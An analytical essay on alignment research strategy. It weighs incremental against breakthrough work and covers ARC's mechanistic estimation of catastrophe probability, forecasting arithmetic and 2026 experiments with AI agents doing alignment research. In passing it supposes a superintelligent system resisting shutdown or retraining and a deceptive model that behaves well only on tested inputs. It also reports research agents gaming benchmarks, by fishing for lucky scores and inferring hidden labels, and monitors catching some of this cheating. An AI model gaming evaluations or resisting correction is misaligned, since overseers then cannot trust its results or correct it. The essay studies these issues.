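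Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, argued for a version of the second premise in 2023. Soares thinks incremental work has little chance of changing the strategic picture, and that progress depends on a few people who have a promising direction of their own. These people don't "stack", in Soares's term, because each newcomer sets off in a new direction, so four times as many of them won't finish in a quarter of the time. In Soares's deliberately crude model, every direction would succeed after 30 years of study, so recruiting more people would produce more solutions, but none of them any sooner. If this is even roughly true, the search has to start early, because spending more later won't speed it up.

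The third premise is that a failed plan may be impossible to correct. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a superintelligent system that went wrong might stop people from switching it off or retraining it. Its developers would therefore need good reasons for confidence in their plan before they trained the system. Irving, Alex HT and colleagues argue in *Sequent* that the experimental programmes at AI companies are unlikely to provide such reasons.

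### Calculating the chance of catastrophe

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is making one of the clearest bets of this kind. ARC wants to calculate how often a model would do something catastrophic, including on inputs that nobody has tried. ARC's *Competing with sampling* writes the quantity as

E[ C(M(x)) ], averaged over inputs x drawn from D

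Here M is the model, D is the range of inputs it might meet, and C is a detector that returns 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The average is therefore the probability of catastrophe, and a developer who could calculate it could train the model to reduce it. The obvious method is to sample many random inputs, run the model on them, and count the catastrophes. If a catastrophe happens on one input in 10^18, a tester would need about 10^18 runs to see one.

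Knowing how the model works could remove most of that work. Suppose the detector returns 1 only when three conditions all hold, each with a chance of one in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The combined chance is then 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18, and measuring each condition separately takes only about three million runs in total. Real networks will be far messier. ARC expects an explanation of a real network to be perhaps as long as the network itself and just as unreadable, so a program would have to use it. Most interpretability research aims instead for explanations that people can understand.

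ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has 2^n possible inputs, a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it returns 1 on all hundred inputs that someone tries. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2^n, which is almost zero, because the analysis gives no reason to expect the other inputs to behave like those hundred. ARC wants this property, perverse as it looks, because a deceptive model might behave well on every input its developers test and still misbehave on others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

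ARC's main conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator G that does at least as well as sampling in the same time, if it has a suitable short explanation of the network. With enough time for 1/ε² runs, this means

(G − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

As stated, this has a loophole, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC's actual version closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the same network. Another version requires a program to build the explanation while the network trains, using about as much compute as the training itself, which would roughly double the total compute needed.

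### What ARC had achieved by 2026

In May 2026 ARC showed that it could beat sampling in a simple case. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with multilayer perceptrons, which are among the plainest neural networks, before any training, when their weights are still random. The task is to estimate a network's average output when its inputs come from a bell curve. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts from the distribution of the inputs and works out approximately how each layer changes it, keeping track of the most important departures from a bell curve. It never runs the network. For layers of n neurons and a fixed number of layers, the time needed to reach an error of about ε grows as

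sampling: n²/ε²

cumulant propagation: n/ε²

so the advantage grows with the width of the network. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations. They did even better on rare events, sometimes estimating to within 30% a probability a hundred times too small for sampling to measure with similar computation. They were often slower by the clock, because ARC hadn't tuned the code for its hardware.

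The basic algorithm dates from 2022, but ARC found the details that made it accurate only after deciding in 2025 to try to outperform sampling. An earlier project, described in the talk *Low probability estimation*, had already beaten simple sampling by examining the internals of networks, and the team then moved to simpler, random networks. ARC's programme, one of the most theoretical in the field, therefore sped up once it had a measurable target. Google DeepMind's interpretability team drew a similar lesson from its own work.

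Trained networks are much harder, because training creates structure that the method doesn't track. Size is evidently not the main obstacle. The networks in the 2026 tests have about 330,000 weights each, all random, but ARC would consider it "a major research breakthrough" to match sampling on a 432-weight model from *AlgZoo*, its collection of tiny trained models.

The rest of the plan is less developed. In a personal overview on ARC's website, ARC researcher Mike Winer lists what a working system would need. ARC has spent very little time on realistic inputs, or on deciding what behaviour the system should reward. It doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning a network's structure into something an estimator can use. One optional part would detect good-looking outputs that a model produced for the wrong reasons, but Winer can't say how it would work.

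ARC is now inviting outsiders to improve the 2026 algorithm through its White-Box Estimation Challenge, which offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random networks. ARC's idea may be the kind of breakthrough that the bet depends on, but four years after its first version, it so far works only on the easiest case.

### Why others prefer methods that already work

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI, was sceptical of ARC's mathematical work in 2023. Almost all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and he expected the same of alignment. The history of reward modelling fits this view, since careful labelling and larger models improved reward models more than any theorem did. Randomised smoothing is an exception, because a tighter proof made it practical.

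But Aschenbrenner's position was closer to a mixture of the two sides of the argument than to either one. Aschenbrenner argued that training on human feedback would fail for superhuman systems because people can't reliably judge work they don't understand. The companies planned to keep improving such methods and then use AI to help with the supervision. Aschenbrenner considered this the most plausible plan available, but too unambitious to be anyone's first choice. Perhaps 300 people worked on alignment then, compared with 100,000 or more in machine learning. Aschenbrenner wanted a huge, well-funded effort in which researchers would use theory to choose methods that might scale and then test them on current models.

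Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, defended accumulation more directly in reply to Ngo. He argued that making an aligned AI is an engineering task, and that engineers usually succeed by improving and combining many parts. Nobody can point to a single insight that made spaceflight possible or took computers from vacuum tubes to microchips.

Small reductions in risk can also add up to a large one. If ten safeguards each remove 5% of the risk that remains, they leave 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the original. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* similarly argues that interpretability is valuable as one safeguard in a portfolio, even though it can't support very confident conclusions.

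Ten independent long-shot projects, each with a 5% chance of removing all the risk, also leave 60% of it on average, so arithmetic alone can't favour either strategy. The choice depends on whether the 5% figures are realistic and whether the safeguards or projects are really independent. A clever system might get past several safeguards by exploiting one weakness they share, and several theories might fail because they rest on the same mistaken assumption.

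### The exchange of December 2025

Supporters of these views disagreed in the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team wanted its research to be useful within about ten years and to have a clear route to making advanced AI go well. Ngo objected that such reasoning discourages people from doing important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had invented them.

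Ngo then described a generation of safety researchers as "marginalist", citing examples such as tests of dangerous capabilities, forecasting, alarming demonstrations, and California's SB-1047, a proposed AI safety law. It looked to Ngo as if everyone had given up on solving the problem.

Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, replied that many people think marginal work can reduce the risk substantially. He thinks the vast majority of progress comes from marginal work, so anyone who believes it can succeed should lean towards it. Another participant agreed, and was unsure whether searching for paradigm shifts would reduce risk even more or just waste a lot of time. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenarios of the future were on Ngo's list, objected that they were part of an ambitious attempt to solve nearly all the problems at once.

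Ngo then conceded having used "marginalist" for two different complaints. The first was that most of the listed work aimed at political results and didn't try to make models more aligned. The second was that Shah's examples, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning, did try to do this but took an engineering approach. Ngo wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. Shah accepted the distinction and made the same reply about engineering, adding that "engineering" now covered a lot of what most people call science.

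Ngo and Shah disagreed less than their opening comments suggested. Ngo put the chance of catastrophe below 50% and agreed that engineering might reduce it, but thought this would involve luck, since such work can also do harm. Shah found it odd to combine that estimate with so much doubt about engineering. If the outcome could go either way, many ordinary actions should be able to change it, so someone who thinks engineering is nearly useless should usually be more pessimistic. This is a good argument unless people can't tell which actions help, and Ngo seems to believe something like that about much of the field, including RLHF and most policy work.

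### Checking the premises against past progress

Past progress supports the first premise fairly well. Several of the ideas behind it fit in a short sentence, such as training against the worst attack you can find, or taking a vote among noisy copies of an input. But Shimi's objection is also sound, because early versions of these ideas, such as the first certified defence for ImageNet, were often unimpressive. None of the insights fully solved its problem, either. Nine years after adversarial training became practical, the best classifier on the standard benchmark still gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong. Alignment may need a compelling insight and then many years of further work.

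Whether incremental work is enough for alignment depends on how reliable AI systems need to be. Between 2017 and 2022, better labelling and larger models turned a method for teaching simulated robots into one used to train ChatGPT. Similar work has not kept reward models reliable when a policy trains hard against them. This record gives Soares's pessimism about incremental work some support if alignment requires systems that almost never fail under pressure, but much less if lower failure rates are enough.

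The failure to stack that Soares describes looks more temporary. Many groups improved adversarial training because they shared a formula and a benchmark, which let them build on one another's work. Work in a field may fail to stack mainly because researchers lack a shared statement of the problem. In that case, a good statement would help a lot even if it solved nothing. Winer reports something like this at ARC, where the matching sampling principle has made the work easy to divide. Academics can each take a type of network they know well and look for an estimator.

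Past cases are least informative about the third premise, because researchers could always try again. When Tramèr's team broke all thirteen of the defences it had chosen, nobody was hurt, and researchers improved their tests. But the inventors of those defences had tested them and believed they worked, which is a warning to anyone who will get only one attempt. Safety measures can, however, affect how many attempts people get. Companies made jailbreaks less dangerous by detecting them and patching afterwards, and limits on what an AI system can do might make its first serious failure survivable. No past case shows whether such limits would hold against a system more capable than its overseers.

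### How long an idea takes to arrive

A simple forecast shows how much depends on the time available. Suppose breakthroughs on a problem arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of at least one in T years is

1 − e^(−λT)

At one a decade, λ is 0.1, and the chance is 26% in three years and 86% in twenty.

This rate roughly matches the record for the seven problems, on which researchers had about seven main ideas between 2017 and 2026, or one per problem per decade. These problems are well known partly because someone had a good idea about them, which biases the estimate upward. Counting only one main idea per problem biases it downward, since work on reward modelling, for example, also led to Constitutional AI.

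An idea is useful only if it fits the problem and people can apply it in time. If each idea has a chance f of fitting and takes d years to reach use, the chance of a usable one becomes

1 − e^(−λf(T − d)), for T greater than d

The delays in past cases ranged from almost nothing to about five years, so d = 2 is a reasonable middle value. The chance that an idea fits is a guess, and the table uses one in four.

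| Average rate of breakthroughs | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in 30 years | 0.8% | 2.5% | 6% | 14% |
| One in 10 years | 2.5% | 7% | 18% | 36% |
| One in 3 years | 8% | 22% | 49% | 78% |

If breakthroughs come once a decade, the allowances for delay and fit cut the three-year chance from 26% to 2.5%, and the twenty-year chance by rather more than half. The three-year chance also changes almost in proportion to the assumed rate of breakthroughs. That rate and the chance of fitting have to be chosen together, since the result depends only on their product. Someone who counts every clever paper as a breakthrough will get a high rate, but few of those papers will fit.

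Delay matters mainly when time is short. A five-year delay cuts the three-year chance at the middle rate to zero, but the twenty-year chance only from 36% to 31%. With Soares's 30-year delay, a new direction would come too late in either case. For an idea that already exists, some of the delay has already passed, which is a reason to look hard at neglected proposals. The design behind natural language autoencoders had been public for about three years before anyone made it work well.

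The formula also assumes that each idea's chance of fitting is independent of the others. If there is instead a one-in-four chance that any such idea would solve alignment, and otherwise none would, the twenty-year probability falls from 36% to 21%, and the probability over any longer period cannot exceed 25%.

People disagree widely about which column to use. In June 2026 Irving and colleagues wrote that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. Google DeepMind's team takes a two-to-five-year horizon seriously enough to favour work that pays off in that time, but says its approach would still make sense if human-level AI were twenty years away. Someone who thought advanced AI was equally likely to arrive three or twenty years after the end of 2026 (in 2029 or 2046) would give a new idea about a 19% chance of arriving in time. The later date would account for 94% of that chance.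 Betting on an idea nobody has had is therefore largely betting that advanced AI will take a long time, unless AI systems speed up the research.

### Dividing the effort

To compare ways of spending a fixed budget, suppose that known methods would remove 40% of the risk if they received all the money, with diminishing returns, so that half the money would remove 28%. Suppose a usable new idea would remove 90% of whatever risk was left, and that the rate of new ideas is proportional to spending. If a share k of the money goes to known methods, the share of the risk left is

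(1 − 0.4√k) × (1 − 0.9p)

where p is the chance of a usable idea in time, from the earlier formula with λ multiplied by 1 − k. The table assumes one breakthrough a decade at full funding and starts from a risk of 100. It also covers the possibility that Ngo's worry is right and known methods achieve nothing against superintelligence.

| Where the money goes | 3 years, known methods help | 3 years, known methods fail | 20 years, known methods help | 20 years, known methods fail |
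|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on a new idea | 98 | 98 | 67 | 67 |
| All on known methods | 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Half on each | 71 | 99 | 59 | 82 |

With three years left, known methods are the better choice for nearly every funder. An even split between known methods and a new idea does better only if the funder is more than 90% sure that known methods would achieve nothing. With twenty years, the even split beats spending everything on known methods, whatever the funder believes about them. Spending everything on the new idea is the best of the three options only if the chance that known methods fail completely is above about 37%. These inputs are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little. But the disagreement between Ngo and Shah would matter much less to a funder who expected superintelligence by 2029 than to one who expected it in the 2040s.

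A long shot can deserve some money even when it will probably fail. The condition is

chance of success × risk removed by success > risk reduction given up elsewhere

In the example, moving the last tenth of the budget from known methods to the long shot gives up about 2 points of risk reduction, because that money was doing the least good. Success would remove about 56 points of risk, so the move is worthwhile if the long shot has a better than 3.7% chance. A tenth of the budget gives it a 4.4% chance over twenty years, which is just enough, and a 0.25% chance over three years, which is far too low.

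The required chance falls if others already pay for known methods. AI companies need their products to follow instructions and resist jailbreaks, so they will fund much of that work anyway, and an extra million dollars from a charity may add little. Some companies also pay for work they are less likely to do themselves. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The fund also supported ARC's work on random networks, according to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026).

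The largest recent example of a mixture is Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 461*, it brought together researchers from the Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a group that works on alignment theory. Its founders, Irving and colleagues, plan a portfolio of theoretical and experimental bets and accept that all of them could fail. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports funding more than twenty times OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project.

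Funders can make long shots cheaper by paying in stages. Suppose a trial costs a fifth of a project's budget and identifies three quarters of the hopeless projects without stopping any good ones. The average cost then falls by more than half, and in the example above the chance of success needed to justify the bet drops from 3.7% to about 1.5%. This works only if researchers can tell early that a project is failing. Winer has named a sign of failure for ARC, saying that if it keeps failing to explain the structure of even toy networks, that "will be a huge red flag".

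## Whether AI-run research changes the pattern

The estimate of one breakthrough per problem per decade comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. Language models labelled features and wrote training data, but people chose the questions, invented the methods and ran the experiments. AI agents can now attempt all of this at much lower cost. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour and spent about $4 an hour on each agent.

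More attempts don't automatically produce more breakthroughs. If n independent attempts each have a chance s of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success (s), a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But if they are all variations on ten ideas, and each idea works or fails as a whole, the chance is only about 1%. Past rates of progress are therefore a poor guide mainly if AI systems can find ideas that people haven't had. The best evidence that they can comes from mathematics in 2026.

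### Two famous problems

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the argument, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account at length. Alpöge wrote that he was trying to combine two ideas from a simpler toy problem, and that he guided the work to a similar situation for the hypothesis itself.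 He credited Claude with many of the surprising steps that followed, and wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". In one of those steps, Claude proposed chaining together a huge number of constructions called theta lifts, about √X of them for a sum over numbers up to X.

Like the breakthroughs in safety research, the proof followed earlier work. It derives from an argument that Stepanov used on a related problem. Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, six weeks before the proof was complete. Anthropic also describes an earlier attempt in which Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result in the process.

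A week before the announcement, a public forecast put the proof in about 2035. Mowshowitz thinks forecasters really expected it somewhat earlier, because many of them rarely update their numbers. AI Impacts' formula doesn't apply, since a forecast isn't a trend, but the result came years before almost anyone expected it.

It's less clear how much expert guidance such results need. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Quanta Magazine contrasted Alpöge's months of work with Claude against the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

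### Checking a proof nobody has read

Alpöge published no ordinary paper. He released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after confirming four things:

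1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several separately written programs accepted it, including two that come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

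Rubinstein (2026) ran further checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* and found that the result depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Understanding the result is taking longer, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of AI models, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

"Checked in Lean" can also mean less than it seems to. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) looks at 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. About 45% came with Lean code, and OpenAI has retracted three of the others because of a sign error. According to a passage from the post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), 290 theorems have Lean code, but for about 38 of them the code never states the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

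Alignment researchers have a harder version of this problem, because nobody has a formal definition of an aligned model. They rely on tests, as the inventors of the failed image defences did, and a weak test is more dangerous when agents can easily produce many ideas. Suppose agents propose 10,000 fixes, of which 10 work, and a benchmark passes those 10 along with 1% of the rest. About 110 fixes pass, and only 10 of them work. A sound proof checker passes no invalid proofs, so mathematicians can generate as many attempts as they like.

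### Whether people can verify a new concept

Alignment researchers disagree about how serious this is. Optimists argue that a concept can be very hard to invent but easy to check once proposed. Relativity, for example, was a huge conceptual leap, yet physicists could test it with calculations and observations. On this view, much of alignment research is like biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results and companies have good commercial reasons to automate the work properly. Only the part that resembles philosophy or long-range forecasting would remain hard to evaluate.

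Sceptics reply that experiments often rest on unnoticed assumptions. One of their examples is the time neurons take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, which some sources put at about 1 millisecond and others at about 10. Repeating both experiments would only produce the same two numbers. The shorter figure probably measures how long the chemical takes to clear the gap between neurons. The people who reported it assumed that reabsorption cleared the gap, but most of the chemical probably drifts away. An experiment could confirm this explanation, but somebody would have to think of it first.

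The sceptics also argue that people can usually check whether an AI reviewer is right when it lists something a paper has missed, but not when it replies that nothing is missing. Optimists answer that the reviewer only has to raise important points about as well as human researchers do, and that companies must solve much the same problem to automate any other science.

I think each side is right about a different task. Overlooking some ideas while searching for a breakthrough doesn't make the ones you find any less true, but overlooking a single flaw while certifying a system as safe may make the conclusion false. The optimists' argument therefore supports using AI to discover methods much more strongly than it supports letting AI decide that a system is safe.

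In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on AI for that decision. They worry most about work that has no clear criteria for success and that people systematically misjudge. An AI that isn't trying to deceive anyone could still write a convincing but wrong safety assessment, because training on human approval tends to leave the errors that people are least likely to catch. Many studies by copies of one model may also share the same mistake.

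Suppose ten studies each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model. If they are independent, all ten miss it about six times in a million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all miss the model when it is false, the chance is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues identify how often studies fail together as the figure that matters, but they don't measure it, and human researchers share assumptions too.

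### What agents have done so far

In some 2025 tests, agents had fairly narrow tasks. One of these tests, EXP-Bench, tested whether agents could complete experiments taken from 51 published AI papers, according to the survey in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In 2026 agents began working on open alignment problems.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

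(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

For example, if the weak model gets 60% right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the score is 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

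That gap exaggerates the agents' advantage. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct labels for a few examples. None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks.

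The best method also worked on mathematics and coding data, which is better evidence that its improvement was real. Another method worked only on mathematics. The team also tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, but the gain was half a point and could have been due to chance. The team suspects the method didn't draw out the model's preferences well enough.

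Chen and colleagues had AI agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked on each failure, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was the geometric mean of the shares of possible improvement it achieved on three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 80%, 50% and 20% on three benchmarks would score 43%, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero, whatever it achieved on the others. The winning methods also helped on a benchmark the agents never saw, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

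For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. On three of the seven, no human idea both improved the safety score and preserved the model's other abilities. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The result is therefore weak evidence that agents have better ideas than people, though it is good evidence that they can search quickly.

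In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The result is impressive for about 2,400 examples, but the audit covered only the failures Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

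Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that current agents aren't good enough at finding such hacks, so agents can't yet reliably monitor one another.

In interpretability, the automated auditor that looked for a model's hidden motive owed its improvement to natural language autoencoders, which people had invented.

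### Search or new ideas?

Most of the gains came from searching among known methods. In Chen's experiment, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. For power-seeking, 95% used preference training, mostly DPO. Scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly.

Wen's agents were somewhat more inventive and succeeded with several approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. The team describes one method, Overlap Density, as alien, but it picks training examples using a possibly new combination of four standard statistics, such as whether similar examples have the same label.

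Agents can be pushed towards novelty. When Chen's team accepted only methods that a language model judged sufficiently new, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41. In the audits, the more novel method did much better on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy. Such mixed results are roughly what one would expect from real exploration, but a high novelty score from a language model falls far short of showing that a method is a breakthrough.

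Experiments have produced different results on whether people still help. Giving Chen's agents a researcher's idea to start from made no difference, while *Aligning Autoresearch* found that people were still pivotal in coming up with ideas. This is probably because Chen's agents had benchmarks to aim at, whereas the agents in *Aligning Autoresearch* had to create them. People seem to add most when nobody has yet decided what to measure, and several of the breakthroughs in safety research began at that stage.

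### What should speed up first

In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". If so, AI should speed up work on attacks before work on defences, because running an attack shows whether it works. The first breakthroughs from AI-run safety research may therefore be corrections to measurements, which would lower some safety scores.

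Research on problems with a dependable score and short experiments should speed up next. Certified robustness is a good candidate because the proof provides the score. So is ARC's work on estimating a network's average output, as long as the events involved are common enough to check the estimates by sampling. Training against well-known failures is already speeding up, although the benchmarks for it are easier to game.

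Progress will probably be slowest where nobody can score the answer, such as when rewarding work that people can't judge or ruling out hidden goals. Some failures may also appear only after an agent has worked for days, which makes each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Alignment research done by AI could then fall behind capability even while moving faster than ever.

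A wide search of known methods produces more papers and higher benchmark scores, so neither would show that breakthroughs have become more common. An agent's idea that wasn't already in the literature would be much better evidence if other groups adopted it and it survived attacks designed to break it. So would a jump in a trusted measure that has stalled, such as robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. None of the methods in these experiments has met either standard.

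A simple count could also help. One breakthrough per problem per decade, across the seven problems, is 0.7 a year. If breakthroughs arrive at random, the chance of three or more in a single year is

1 − e^(−0.7) × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7²/2)

or about 3%. Three in 2027 would therefore be fairly strong evidence of a faster rate, provided people judged them by the same standard as the earlier seven. The verdict might take a while, because reward modelling needed five years to reach a product.
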